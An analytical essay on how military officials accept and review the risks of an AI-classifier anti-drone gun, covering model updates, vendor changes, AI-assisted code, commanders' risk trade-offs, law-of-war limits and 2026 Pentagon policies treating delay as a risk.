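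Badly written limits could let a system get much worse in small steps. If each monthly update is allowed an error rate up to 10 per cent higher than the last, the rate could triple in a year (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1), so testers should compare each update with the version that the official originally accepted. Showing that a rare type meets its limit also takes many passes. Establishing an error rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 passes without an error, and at one base the rare type makes only 20 passes a year. At that rate, a fleet of 200 guns would record 3,000 in nine months.

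Monitoring after deployment can catch problems that nobody thought to test for. Under the test manual, a programme manager must write down in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. A trigger based on the total number of errors would miss the gun's problem, because the update would cut the number of helicopters the fleet mislabels from about 200 a year to 100, while errors for the rare type would rise from four a year to forty. A trigger of three rare-type errors across the fleet in a month would have about a two-in-three chance of being met in the first month after the update. With the old classifier, chance alone would set it off about once in 17 years. Staff at a single base would see one such error every five years and would probably draw no conclusion from it.

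Somebody has to compare the gun's labels with flight records to get these counts, because the soldier doesn't catch every error. Software can instead watch for drift, a change in what the sensors receive, and might raise an alarm on the first snowy day. It could also give false alarms, or miss a tactic that uses ordinary-looking drones. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, finds no consensus on how often to repeat full evaluations and urges the department to study the question.

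Expiry dates require someone to review an accepted risk even if no warning has prompted it. But the dates aren't tied to when the risk changes. An annual acceptance could span twelve monthly updates, and an enemy could adopt a new tactic the day after a renewal. Officials may also renew out of habit if nothing bad has happened. A shared record makes old acceptances easier to spot. Under a rule from the Air Force (2023), its Life Cycle Management Center keeps a database of accepted High and Serious risks that other safety offices can view.

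The quickest remedy for a problem is usually to reinstall the old version, which already has a signed acceptance, but that acceptance covered the old conditions. The developer may have retrained the classifier because the enemy had new drones, and the old version still won't recognise them. For the gun, reinstalling the old version would cut the rare type's risk tenfold but double the total risk.

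A programme would probably need several of these methods together. For the gun, an official could agree limits for each helicopter type, have testers who don't work for the developer check every update against them, and require the fleet to count errors by type. The official would need to sign again only when an update broke a limit, when the gun moved to a new theatre, when a new enemy tactic became known, and once a year in case a problem had gone unnoticed.

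### When a vendor supplies the model

A programme can't manage changes that it doesn't know about, and a vendor that runs the gun's classifier on its own computers could replace the model without telling the programme. The White House memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to prevent vendors from making material changes without approval, but a vendor and a safety engineer may disagree about what is material. For example, a vendor might consider pruning the model immaterial even if it makes the classifier more likely to misidentify a rare helicopter. A contract could prevent this disagreement by requiring notice of every change to the weights, the settings and the software that prepares images for the model.

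The programme could also check for changes itself by sending the vendor's classifier the same 1,000 recordings each morning and comparing the labels and confidence scores with the previous day's. A fixed classifier should give the same answers, so a difference would suggest that something had changed, but it wouldn't show whether the gun had become more dangerous. If the model is stored on the gun, the programme can check the model file directly. The Department of War instruction requires a verifiable record of where software came from and how its developers built it.

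Monthly replacements would strain the acceptance process even if the vendor announced every one. If the gun's risk stayed Serious and each version needed its own acceptance, a programme executive officer would have to accept this one hazard 120 times in ten years, each time with the users' agreement. At one base, only about 83 friendly passes would occur before each version was replaced. The pressure to update may be greater for general-purpose models, because the Pentagon has a 30-day target for adopting new ones.

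Vendors may also refuse to share what testers need. The Department of Defense's 2024 test manual requires programme managers to give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, which a company with many other customers may regard as trade secrets. The manual doesn't apply to generative AI (models that produce text, images or code), which the department planned to include once test procedures matured. Its requirements therefore don't cover commercial language models, which vendors replace often.

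A programme could avoid much of this by buying a fixed copy of a model and deciding for itself when to update. But it would get improvements and security fixes later, and the vendor might eventually stop supporting the old version.

### Software that AI helps to write

AI tools can also change the ordinary code around the classifier, including the code for the trigger lock. Under the Department of War instruction of September 2026, a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, subject it to much the same reviews and tests as other code, and remain fully accountable for it. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) took this to mean that staff could be held responsible if things go badly. Teams must also record which models, versions and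 significant datasets they used to generate or test software. If a coding tool were later found to make a particular mistake, this record would help the programme find which parts of the gun's software to recheck.

The required approval is a code review and doesn't replace risk acceptance. A changed trigger lock, for example, would still need testing and an acquisition official's signature. The section on AI doesn't require the reviewer to come from outside the development team, and the reviewer may know nothing about helicopter traffic. AI tools may also produce changes faster than people can read them carefully, and a reviewer who has just approved 200 good changes may be no more alert than the soldier at the screen.

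It is unclear whether the approval rule covers a retrained classifier. An automated process produces the new weights, but the rule's wording seems to be aimed at code from AI tools, and nobody could usefully review weights line by line. The instruction's requirement for benchmarks fits the classifier better. For each AI-enabled capability, the services must set measurable performance benchmarks, check that it meets them before deployment, and monitor them continuously in operation. But the services choose the benchmarks, and if the gun's only benchmark were average accuracy, the update that endangers the rare helicopter would pass.

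### Can anyone accept a weapon that learns in use?

A gun that learned from each day's traffic would soon differ from the configuration on file, so its test results would go out of date. Whenever it mistook a helicopter for a drone and the soldier tried to fire without noticing the error, the gun might also treat this as confirmation that the helicopter was a drone. An enemy could exploit the learning too, for example by flying decoys past the base for weeks.

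The Department of Defense test manual requires testers of systems that learn to describe any unexpected behaviour that emerges as the system changes. Their plans must also state how often the system is trained and whether training continues during tests. This information would help an official understand the gun, but it would not give the official a stable configuration whose risks they could accept.

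One solution is for the gun to collect recordings and for a copy of the classifier to learn from them elsewhere. Engineers then test the new version before installing it on the gun. This is ordinary retraining, so an official can accept each version or agree on limits in advance. The gun would adapt more slowly, but adapting within a few days might be fast enough.

If the classifier has to learn on the gun, the official could assume the worst, that it labels every helicopter a drone, and rely on safeguards that don't learn. With the corridor in force and the soldier performing as before, there would be 50 attempts to fire at a helicopter over ten years. For the risk to be Serious and not High, the expected number of shootings must be below 0.001. If p is the lock's failure rate, then

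50 × p < 0.001, so p < 1/50,000.

The lock in this example fails one time in 100, so it would have to be more than 500 times as reliable. If engineers could build and test such a lock, an official could accept the gun without knowing what its classifier would learn. For the same reason, an official could easily accept a learning program that only suggests when to clean the camera, provided that nobody's safety depends on the advice.

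## May a commander accept a very high risk for a large military benefit?

A commander usually may, if someone senior enough agrees. The U.S. Army tells commanders in its risk management manual that they "need not be risk averse", and lets forces attempt even high-risk operations when a commander judges that the total benefits exceed the total costs. If a risk is extremely high, the top level on the Army's scale, the staff must carefully weigh the possible loss against the possible gain. The manual's principles set no upper limit on risk, so if a risk exceeds one officer's tolerance, the decision goes up the chain of command until someone accepts or refuses the risk.

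A commander may have a good reason to accept an extremely high risk, because the Army's matrix gives that rating to any hazard that is likely to kill someone. The manual describes an extremely high risk as an expected loss of the ability to accomplish the mission. If that were true of every such risk, nobody would accept one for the sake of that same mission.

The U.S. Army's 2023 safety regulation lets each major command decide who may accept which risks, so a command can also bar everyone in it from accepting the highest level. U.S. Army Cadet Command's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Countermeasure Worksheet* (2001) lists a rank for every risk level except extremely high, which it marks "Not Applicable". This presumably meant that nobody in the command could accept such a risk. Cadet Command trains student officers, and hardly any exercise would be worth a likely death. The form is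 old and has little bearing on combat, but it shows that a command can easily set an upper limit on the risks it accepts.

The U.S. Air Force has a stricter test. Under its January 2026 instruction, people should accept a risk only when the benefit "significantly outweighs" the potential losses. However, the instruction doesn't define "significantly", and the heading of the same paragraph requires only that benefits outweigh costs. Risk management can't justify breaking the law, however large the benefit. A separate publication covers base defence, so a commander who wanted to use the base-defence gun at an air base would also have to check the rules in that publication.

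The table compares these rules with the technical, British and Canadian ones.

| Rules | Who may accept the top level of risk | For how long | What benefit they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| US technical safety standard | The service's top acquisition official, if a user representative agrees | For a given configuration and event | None specified |
| US Army, for commanders | Whoever the major command has named | Until circumstances change, or as the command decides | The gain outweighs the loss |
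| US Air Force, for commanders | Whoever the command has named | Left to the command | The gain significantly outweighs the loss |
| British military aviation | The head of the service, as senior duty holder | While the risk stays as low as reasonably practicable and tolerable | Enough to make the remaining risk tolerable |
| British aircraft outside their declared envelope | The operational commander | Up to 72 hours, except in the most exceptional circumstances | Recorded reasons |
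| Canadian airworthiness | A person assigned by the operational authority | Subject to deadlines in the record | Unclear |

Using a dangerous weapon for three days instead of thirty reduces the expected benefit and the expected harm by about the same proportion, so a time limit doesn't improve the trade-off. The limit is useful only because it makes someone reconsider the decision.

### One month with the gun

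Suppose the base expects a month of drone attacks. Without the gun, the drones would kill an expected 4 people. With it they would kill 0.5, but there is a chance p that the gun shoots down a friendly helicopter and kills all ten people aboard. (The base would switch the gun off after one such shooting, so the calculation ignores a second.) Counting only lives, the commander should use the gun if

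0.5 + 10p < 4, so p < 0.35.

About 83 friendly helicopters pass the gun in a month, and the U.S. Army's example for Likely is one harmful event in about 1,000 exposures, so the risk becomes extremely high once p, the chance of shooting down a friendly helicopter, reaches about 8 per cent. If p is between 8 and 35 per cent, the risk has the worst rating on the commander's scale, but using the gun is still expected to save more people than it kills.

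The Air Force's wording would narrow that range. If "significantly" meant that the benefit had to be at least twice the loss, the 3.5 lives the gun saves would have to be at least 20p, and the limit would fall to 17.5 per cent. If it meant five times, the limit would be 7 per cent, and the commander could never accept an extremely high risk from this gun.

The next table shows how p depends on what the commander believes about the gun. It starts from the usual test figures, in which the classifier mislabels one helicopter in 1,000, the soldier misses one such error in 20, and the trigger lock fails one time in 100.

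| What the commander assumes | p for the month | Expected deaths with the gun on |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works as it did in tests | 1 in 24,000 | 0.5 |
| The lock is broken | 0.4% | 0.54 |
| The lock is broken and the soldier catches no errors | 8% | 1.3 |
| The same, and the classifier errs 4 times as often as in tests | 28% | 3.3 |
| The same, and the classifier errs 10 times as often as in tests | 57% | 6.2 |

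Leaving the gun off would lead to an expected 4 deaths, so the commander should use it in every case except the last. But a gun with a broken lock and an exhausted crew, on a snowy coast where nobody has tested the classifier, could be in either of the last two rows, and the commander has no obvious way to tell which.

Tests might not settle it either. Suppose the gun's developer has recordings of 300 helicopters over snow, and the classifier labels them all correctly. At 95 per cent confidence, its error rate could still be as high as one in 100, the rate in the bottom row of the table. If nothing else would stop a wrong label from leading to a shot, the developer would need about 580 recordings without an error to show with the same confidence that p is below 35 per cent.

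A commander who wants to minimise expected deaths doesn't need that much confidence. Suppose the commander thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the classifier works as well as in tests and a 10 per cent chance that it is ten times worse. Averaging the two gives a p of about 13 per cent and 1.8 expected deaths, so the gun should stay on. The commander would switch it off only if the bad case seemed more than about 56 per cent likely.

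A more cautious commander might insist on being confident that p is below 35 per cent, and would switch the gun off given the same 300 recordings. Averaging does better over many decisions if the commander's guesses are sound, but the cautious approach gives some protection if they are too optimistic, which is a real danger for someone who badly wants the gun to work. The Army's method reduces probability to a single word, so a general who reads "Likely" on the worksheet can't tell how unsure the staff were or which approach they took.

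The estimate of 4 deaths could be wrong as well. If the gun always prevents seven-eighths of the deaths that drones would otherwise cause, and D is the number of deaths expected without it, then the limit is

p < 0.0875 × D.

With 4 expected deaths the limit is 35 per cent, but with one it is about 9 per cent, and with 0.1 it is below 1 per cent. Intelligence officers could easily be wrong by that much about a month of attacks. The base can also lower D itself. If moving everyone's beds into shelters would cut the expected deaths from 4 to 1, the commander should compare the gun with the shelters, not with an unprotected base. A 20 per cent chance that the gun kills ten people, which was acceptable with 4 expected deaths, would then be too high.

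Expected deaths also leave out how people feel about the possible outcomes. At a p of 30 per cent, using the gun saves half a life on average, but it kills ten of the commander's own side in nearly one month in three. Many officers would refuse that trade, and they would have practical reasons too. Crews who thought the gun might shoot them down could stop flying to the base, which would make wounded soldiers wait longer for treatment.

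### When the people in danger are civilians

If the helicopter is a civilian air ambulance with ten people aboard, the arithmetic is the same, but the legal questions are different. Under the law of war, a commander must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The Australian Army article in The Cove describes distinction, proportionality and precaution as the legal standard that Australia shares with its allies, although their AI policies are worded differently. The test is what a reasonable commander would have done. The United States has not joined the treaty that sets these rules out most fully, as Shanahan notes, but it has accepted the basic principles.

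These rules don't forbid every action that might kill a civilian. But a commander can't decide whether civilian harm is "excessive" by subtracting the number of soldiers saved from the number of civilians killed. Protecting soldiers can count towards the military advantage, though lawyers disagree about how much weight it deserves. The duty to take precautions applies even when the expected civilian harm is small.

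Suppose the gun could go on either side of the base. On the east side, it would cut the month's expected deaths among soldiers to 0.5, but debris from the drones it hit would kill an expected 0.3 people in a nearby village. On the west side, debris would fall on empty ground, but the gun would cover the base less well, and expected deaths among soldiers would be 0.9. The east side has the lower total, 0.8 against 0.9. But a commander who compared only the totals would ignore the legal question of whether the west side is a feasible way to spare the villagers. If it is, the commander should use it, even though the total is slightly higher. If it isn't, perhaps because the gun couldn't protect the runway from there, the commander still has to judge whether the danger to the village is excessive.

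One moral reason to treat the villagers differently is that they haven't agreed to the risk. Soldiers have at least joined a force that trains them, gives them shelters and warns them of attacks (conscripts have agreed to much less). The gun may not protect the villagers at all. The helicopter crews are in between, because they accepted the dangers of military service but probably not the danger of being shot down by their own side. The rule of proportionality doesn't cover them if they are soldiers, so they depend on the safety rules and on whoever signs the worksheet.

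The commander's matrix does include civilian harm. The U.S. Army gives "unacceptable collateral damage" as an example of a Catastrophic consequence and significant collateral damage as an example of a Critical one. These ratings help to send a dangerous plan to a more senior officer, but they can't make the plan lawful. A commander with a month to plan has time to get proper legal advice, but one in the middle of an attack may have only seconds. The article in The Cove suggests questions for the legal adviser in that situation, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence that doesn't come from the AI system. For the gun, that evidence might be the camera image or a call to the helicopter's pilot.

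The law may sometimes favour using AI. According to Shanahan, Iben Yde of the Royal Danish Defence College says that states arguably have an implicit obligation to use new technology to limit suffering in war. If the classifier let soldiers fire fewer shots over the village than they would by eye, leaving it off could be the less careful choice. This argument supports using a system that has been shown to spare civilians, but gives little support for using one that only might spare them.

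### How a good total can hide a bad night

Braun and colleagues accept that a defence system can be worth a serious risk. They divide the risks into three categories and compare what happens if a force deploys the system with what happens if it doesn't. The table applies their scheme to the gun.

| Category | If the base uses the gun | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended harm caused by the system | The gun shoots down a helicopter, or debris hits the village | An accident in transport, storage or maintenance |
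| Intended harm caused by the system | The gun destroys drones | None |
| Harm caused by the external threat | Fewer drones get through, but the enemy may attack the gun or escalate | Drones attack without opposition from the gun |

Braun and colleagues see little or no justification for the harm a weapon causes when there is no external threat. If the weapon reduces the threat enough, they think the overall balance may justify or even require its use. The balance excludes the second category, destroying the drones, because that is the gun's purpose.

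Their comparison shows that the calculation for the month left out debris, storage accidents and attacks that the gun itself might attract. If the enemy sent extra drones to destroy the gun and killed one more person, the limit on p would fall from 35 to 25 per cent. Deterrence could raise the limit, if the enemy saw the gun and sent fewer drones.

Braun and colleagues take their warning about good averages from Philip Koopman and William Widen, who used the term "risk subsidy" when writing about automated cars in 2023. A car might be very safe on motorways but often fail to see road workers. The lives saved on motorways would then conceal, or subsidise, the danger to the workers.

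The gun could have the same problem in fog. Suppose the month has 27 clear nights, when the danger to helicopters is negligible, and 3 foggy ones, each with an 8 per cent chance of a shooting. Over the month, p is about 22 per cent. That is below the limit of 35 per cent, and the expected deaths are 2.7 instead of 4, so a commander who looked only at the monthly figures would leave the gun on even on the foggy nights.

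On a foggy night, however, the gun saves an expected 0.12 lives and costs 0.8. If attacks are equally likely in all weathers, switching it off on those three nights reduces the month's expected deaths from 2.7 to

(27/30 × 0.5) + (3/30 × 4) = 0.85.

The decision for foggy nights was a bad one, but the gun's good record on clear nights had hidden this. The commander could have discovered it by asking for separate figures for clear and foggy nights, if the engineers had them. The answer could change if the enemy attacked mainly in fog, because the gun would then provide most of its benefit on the nights when it was most dangerous.

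Braun and colleagues say that their own balance is not a risk subsidy, because it weighs the benefit and the collateral damage within one scenario and doesn't add up results from different ones. This works best when the weapon and the attack endanger the same people, as when a missile battery drops debris on the town it defends, which would otherwise be bombed. But the base's gun protects soldiers and drops debris on villagers within the same scenario. Keeping the comparison within one scenario therefore doesn't guarantee that the people who bear the risk get the benefit, so an official should ask for the figures by group as well as by condition.

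### Systems that no commander should be able to approve

Some systems might be too dangerous to leave to anyone's judgement at the time of use. Shanahan proposes five levels for military AI, which he and others developed from a model by R.S. Panwar, a retired Indian general. They discussed the levels in informal talks among specialists from several countries and presented them at an international summit in the Netherlands in February 2023.

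Level 1 covers weapons with excessive risk. The standard example is AI that replaces human judgement in a decision to launch nuclear weapons. Levels 2 and 3 cover permitted weapons with high and medium risk respectively, and the two levels differ in how strict the safeguards must be. Level 4 covers software that supports decisions in combat, such as a program that plans attacks. Level 5 covers other support software, such as that used in personnel or finance offices.

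A commander could not use a Level 1 system, however much it might help in a particular battle. States would weigh the benefits earlier, when deciding which systems belong in Level 1. Shanahan would put a system there after "a comprehensive benefit-risk analysis", if the overwhelming majority of states thought that nobody should use or even develop it. The exclusion could be permanent or last for a set period.

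Making that decision in advance has a clear advantage in the worst cases. A commander facing defeat will nearly always see an enormous benefit in one more weapon, so a test based on benefit offers the least protection when the commander is most tempted to take the risk. The calculation also becomes useless if nobody can estimate p and the loss could be a nuclear war. A fixed rule may exclude a system that would have saved lives, but excluding it only for a set period reduces this problem, because states can reconsider if the technology improves. The proposal has no legal force, though. Shanahan sees it as voluntary self-regulation and considers a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons highly unlikely.

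The levels are much less useful for deciding whether to switch the gun on. Shanahan would normally rate a purely defensive autonomous system as medium, so the gun would probably be at Level 3 even if it fired by itself. It would stay there if the trigger lock broke, although its technical risk might then be High and the commander's risk extremely high. The classifier could be at Level 4 if a company sold it as separate software that only advised the soldier. Shanahan suggests that forces might tolerate more risk at that level than for a weapon, but the helicopter crews would face the same danger. He wants assessments to consider urgency, military need and the consequences of forgoing a system, but somebody would still have to weigh these factors for each base.

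### How much should the commander decide?

The best argument for leaving this decision to the commander is that the right answer depends on the threat, which can change overnight. In the example, the acceptable p rose from under 1 per cent to 35 per cent as the expected deaths rose from 0.1 to 4. A single limit set in Washington for every base would be far too strict for some and far too lax for others. The commander also knows things that are not in any database, such as that the air ambulance is running an hour late and its radio is working.

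Waiting for permission can be dangerous too. The U.S. Air Force tells its people that risk management should not delay necessary actions, and that they sometimes have to decide quickly with limited information. It also warns that the process doesn't replace leadership or good judgement.

The commander's main disadvantage is not knowing p. The officer described in The Cove is responsible for recommendations from a system that the officer did not build or review and cannot fully audit.

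Pressure makes this worse. The drones threaten the commander's own soldiers, whereas the helicopter crews may belong to another unit and the villagers are civilians. Even a fair-minded officer could give more weight to the soldiers nearby. Having to decide quickly can also impair judgement. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, based on accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers, that Israeli personnel had relied heavily on a targeting system called Lavender in Gaza. The article in The Cove cites reports that they approved its recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military rejected the magazine's figures and said the system was a database that helped analysts and did not replace them. The dispute makes Lavender weak evidence about how often commanders rush, but an officer who had to decide in 20 seconds could hardly do more than accept the system's recommendation.

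Some of the harm may also occur far from the base. If the host country closed its airspace after losing a helicopter to the gun, soldiers at other bases could lose their supplies or air support. The U.S. Air Force tells its staff to look for political and reputational hazards, such as restricted access to airspace or bases. A base commander can list such a hazard, but someone at a regional headquarters is better placed to judge how likely it is. That person would also know whether losing this base's runway would endanger troops elsewhere, which would be a reason to accept more risk.

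Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, thinks doctrine and political leaders should set the balance between missing a threat and attacking the innocent in advance. His example is a white van that might carry explosives or a family. Any system, human or automatic, will sometimes make each kind of error, and reducing one tends to increase the other. Santoro wants the balance set beforehand because people under fire are tired, stressed and inconsistent. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing instead of overruling single decisions.

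Critics reply that no designer can foresee every battle. Santoro answers that a situation too strange for a well-trained model will probably defeat a hurried human too. That seems right for a soldier who sees only what the classifier sees, and experiments on people who supervise machines partly support it. It is less convincing for a commander with other sources of information, because one phone call about the air ambulance could help more than another thousand training images. The argument also concerns individual decisions to fire, so it doesn't show that a designer should decide whether a base uses the gun this month.

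A fixed balance would also be a problem because the right balance for the gun changes with the threat. Leaders could instead publish, in advance, a limit on p for each level of threat, with a lower limit wherever civilians were in danger. Engineers would supply p for each kind of weather and say how unsure they were. The commander would supply the threat level, and a headquarters with no soldiers at the base would check both p and the threat level. The commander would still have real discretion in judging the threat, which is the part of the problem a commander knows best.

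A more senior officer could let the commander exceed the limit for a stated period, with conditions that would end the approval early. For the month with the broken lock, the gun might have to stay off in fog, and the crew might have to switch it off at once if the classifier mislabels two helicopters. At the tested rate of one error in 1,000 passes, two errors in a month would happen by chance only about one time in 300, so they would be a strong sign that the commander had accepted a much larger risk than the one on the form.

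## Should delay be counted as a risk?

A base waiting for an anti-drone gun can lose people to drones while officials decide whether the gun is safe. The programme's hazard tracking system won't record those deaths, because it covers only harm the gun might cause. Supporters of faster approval argue that a process that counts the harm of using a weapon but not the harm of withholding it will approve too few weapons, and too late.

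Part of the argument is that officials are more likely to be blamed for approving a weapon than for delaying it. If an official approves the gun and it shoots down a helicopter, investigators will find the official's signature. But most people will blame the enemy if drones kill three people while the official waits for more tests. An official who wants to stay out of trouble may therefore ask for more tests even when the delay would lead to more deaths than the tests would prevent.

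Suppose officials want a one-month trial over snow before a base may use the gun. They see a one in ten chance that the trial will reveal a fault that would otherwise make the gun shoot down a helicopter with ten people aboard, so the trial saves an expected one life. The gun would prevent seven-eighths of the deaths that drones would cause that month. If D is the number of deaths expected without the gun, the trial is worth the wait only if

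0.875 × D < 1, so D < 1.14.

At a base where drones would kill an expected four people, the trial would lead to an expected 3.5 deaths and prevent one. Where drones would kill an expected 0.1 people, the trial would lead to only about 0.09 deaths for the one it prevents, so officials should insist on it.

### Urgent needs in Iraq

The Pentagon's rules for urgent wartime needs already take delay into account. They cover needs that could lead to deaths or the failure of a critical mission if unmet, and they aim to get equipment to troops in under two years. A law of October 2004 went further by letting the defense secretary waive rules on requirements, testing and the choice of supplier after recording in writing that a gap in equipment had led to deaths in combat.

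The best-known case began in February 2005, when Marine commanders in western Iraq urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant trucks, known as MRAPs, because roadside bombs were killing troops in lighter vehicles. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2008 that Marine Corps staff had let the request lapse after the corps decided to rely on Humvees with added armour. Robert Gates, then defense secretary, made MRAPs the department's top purchasing priority in May 2007, more than two years after the request. The department then ordered them from several makers and kept testing them during production.

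Supporters of speed can fairly cite this delay, but safety testing didn't cause it. A quicker safety review would have made no difference because the Marine Corps had chosen another vehicle.

The number of lives lost to the delay is also disputed. Pentagon officials credited MRAPs with saving thousands of lives. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan found in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations* (2013) that armoured Humvees had reduced deaths in Army infantry units, but that replacing the Humvees with MRAPs did not reduce deaths much further. If the same was true of the Marines, far fewer people died because of the delay than its critics believed. MRAPs were also tall and heavy, and they are probably the armoured trucks in Smith's rollover example.

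### The AI strategy of January 2026

Hegseth extended the argument to military AI in general in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). He told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", AI developers' term for a system's behaviour not fully matching what people intend. Under the 2004 law, a secretary had to identify a particular gap that had already led to deaths. Hegseth's memo ranks the two dangers in advance for every AI system, without figures for either.

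He also told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". At a quiet base in the United States, officials could then decide about the gun as if drones would kill four people in the next month, when the realistic figure was 0.1. They would skip a snow trial that would have prevented more deaths than the delay caused.

The strategy calls for the latest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for choosing what to buy. The target applies to general-purpose models, so it would affect the gun only if one of them replaced the classifier. The Pentagon's AI office must measure how fast the strategy's main projects deploy, how much people use AI systems, and what effect the systems have on missions. The strategy sets no separate measure of accidents or near misses, so a project could look successful while its hazards got worse.

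The under secretary for research and engineering was to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of things that hold projects back includes authorisations to operate, testing and certification. The rule that only a service's top acquisition official may accept a High risk is department policy, not statute. On a literal reading, the board could therefore waive it for the gun, though Hegseth may not have intended that.

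The under secretary's office also writes the safety instructions that the board could set aside. Congress must be told within 30 days if the deputy secretary waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon. The Department of War strategy does not require such notice for the board's waivers.

### The counter-drone memos

Hegseth's counter-drone rules are more specific. His memo of 28 September 2026 required officials who review or approve counter-drone requests to treat delay as an operational risk, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. Under the corrected version of 5 November, officials must record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. The correction removed references to a deputy general counsel and sent completed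 legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser, Vincent reported.

*Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a news summary of the department's announcement, reports that an official who refuses a request must give written reasons. If nobody has acted on a request after 30 days, the requester notifies the defense secretary's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. The memo doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise the safety of the public or the troops.

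Officials may also give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals if tests support a low or manageable risk. This is probably the most useful part of the policy, because it reduces the harm done by keeping a system off during testing. Suppose it snows on half the nights, attacks are equally likely on all of them, and the suspected fault occurs only in snow. With two expected deaths, keeping the gun off throughout the month-long trial would lead to 1.75 deaths and prevent one. Keeping it off only on snowy nights would lead to 0.875 deaths and still prevent one, so the trial would be worth holding.

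Once a weapon has passed a safety review, the services may not review it again for the same configuration and use unless an important change has made it riskier. This avoids pointless work if a second desert base wants the same gun. But if a base on a snowy coast wants it, someone has to decide whether defending a base in snow is the same "use case", and the requester will have a reason to say yes, because that avoids another review.

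Vincent reported that the task force will also store hazard assessments, approved mitigations and threat intelligence for all these reviews. A base could learn from the shared file that the classifier has trouble with one type of helicopter, which it might never have discovered alone. But every base may also copy the same mistake. Suppose each team has a 70 per cent chance of noticing that the classifier fails in fog. If every base reuses one team's assessment, there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody notices, compared with 9 per cent if two teams work independently.

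### Who checks the harm of delay?

It seems fair to ask officials for reasons when they refuse a weapon as well as when they approve one. But a refusal leads to a report to the task force almost at once, while a shooting involving an approved weapon, if one ever happens, will probably come after the official has moved on. To avoid blame, officials who used to refuse too often could now approve too often.

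Much then depends on the estimate of the harm a delay would cause. The base that wants the gun knows most about local drone attacks, but it has a reason to exaggerate them. The task force receives the reports of delays, and its job is to get counter-drone weapons into use. Its spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, told Vincent that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy", so it will probably seldom conclude that a delay was worthwhile.

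Intelligence agencies have less at stake. The task force has turned to them for assessments of the real-world threat (Vincent, 2026, *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input*). They could help estimate D, the deaths expected without the gun, but they are less likely to know how many of those deaths the gun would prevent. Engineers would have to supply that figure from trials against realistic drones. The same kind of question about MRAPs was still in dispute after years of combat.

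*Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), a warning sent to the defense secretary in January by the department's watchdog, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, independently supports the view that inaction is dangerous. But the warning is too general for an official to estimate the harm a month's delay would do at one base. The watchdog might later provide a check on the new system too. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services' Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026), which began in April, examines how the services follow the task force's policies on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. However, it began five months before the September memo and may not cover it.

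For now, officials check hazards much more closely than they check the harm of delay. The department has announced no method for rating the risk of inaction comparable to the one it uses for hazards. A requester could write "drone attack likely" without stating the time period, how many people might die, or how many of them the gun would save.

Estimates are easier to test together than one at a time, because a single month without an attack doesn't prove that an attack was unlikely. Suppose that in each of 200 requests, a base estimates a one in ten chance of an attack in the next month. About 20 attacks should follow. If there are only three, officials will know that the bases are overestimating the threat and can discount the next request. The same file could include the mishaps that followed approvals, so that the task force could see the harm caused by haste as well as by delay.

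The record should also separate time spent waiting from time spent testing. Nobody learns anything about the gun while a form sits on a desk for five months, but a month of trials may prevent a shooting. If officials record both as delay, they may cut the trial because it's easier to cancel a trial than to clear a backlog.

A service could avoid making some of these judgements under pressure by deciding in peacetime which rules it would relax in war. A document like the Navy's new data and AI strategy, which *Navy develops strategy to weaponize data, AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported in July, could contain such a list. If drones attacked a base twice in a week, an advance approval for the gun might let the base install a retrained classifier after automated tests alone, for 30 days, provided that the trigger lock works. Engineers would have months to argue about those conditions instead of one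 night. The conditions would need to be specific. If "wartime" were enough, a department that already says it is on a wartime footing might apply the relaxed rules all the time.

### The case against racing

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) reject the kind of reasoning Hegseth later adopted. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and their main targets are AI companies and "AI safety" organisations. They argue that claims about an arms race with China have replaced public debate on how much harm from AI is acceptable.

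Their counterexample is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. During the Cold War, he proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks people already accept, with a design target of 0.1 deaths. He thought that in a democracy technical experts should estimate risks and let others decide whether to accept them.

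A limit of this kind would be easy to apply to the gun. Suppose 200 crew members regularly fly past the base, four to a helicopter. Without the trigger lock or the no-fly corridor, the gun would be expected to kill two of them in ten years. That is a rate of 1,000 deaths per million crew members a year, ten times Starr's upper limit. The lock would reduce the rate to 10 per million a year, which is well within the limit but still 100 times the design target.

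Khlaaf and Myers West cite MIL-STD-882 as defining thresholds for acceptable risk, but the standard leaves the decision about what is acceptable to whoever has the authority to accept the risk. The US military therefore had no public limit that arms-race reasoning could have lowered. This weakens Khlaaf and Myers West's historical account but arguably strengthens their case for setting a public limit.

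They also object to treating alignment as safety. Alignment concerns whether a system does what people intend, whereas safety engineers ask what harm it might cause, even when it works as intended. The gun's classifier has no goals of its own, but it can still mistake a helicopter for a drone. Hegseth weighs slowness against imperfect alignment, and it's unclear whether he meant to include such mistakes.

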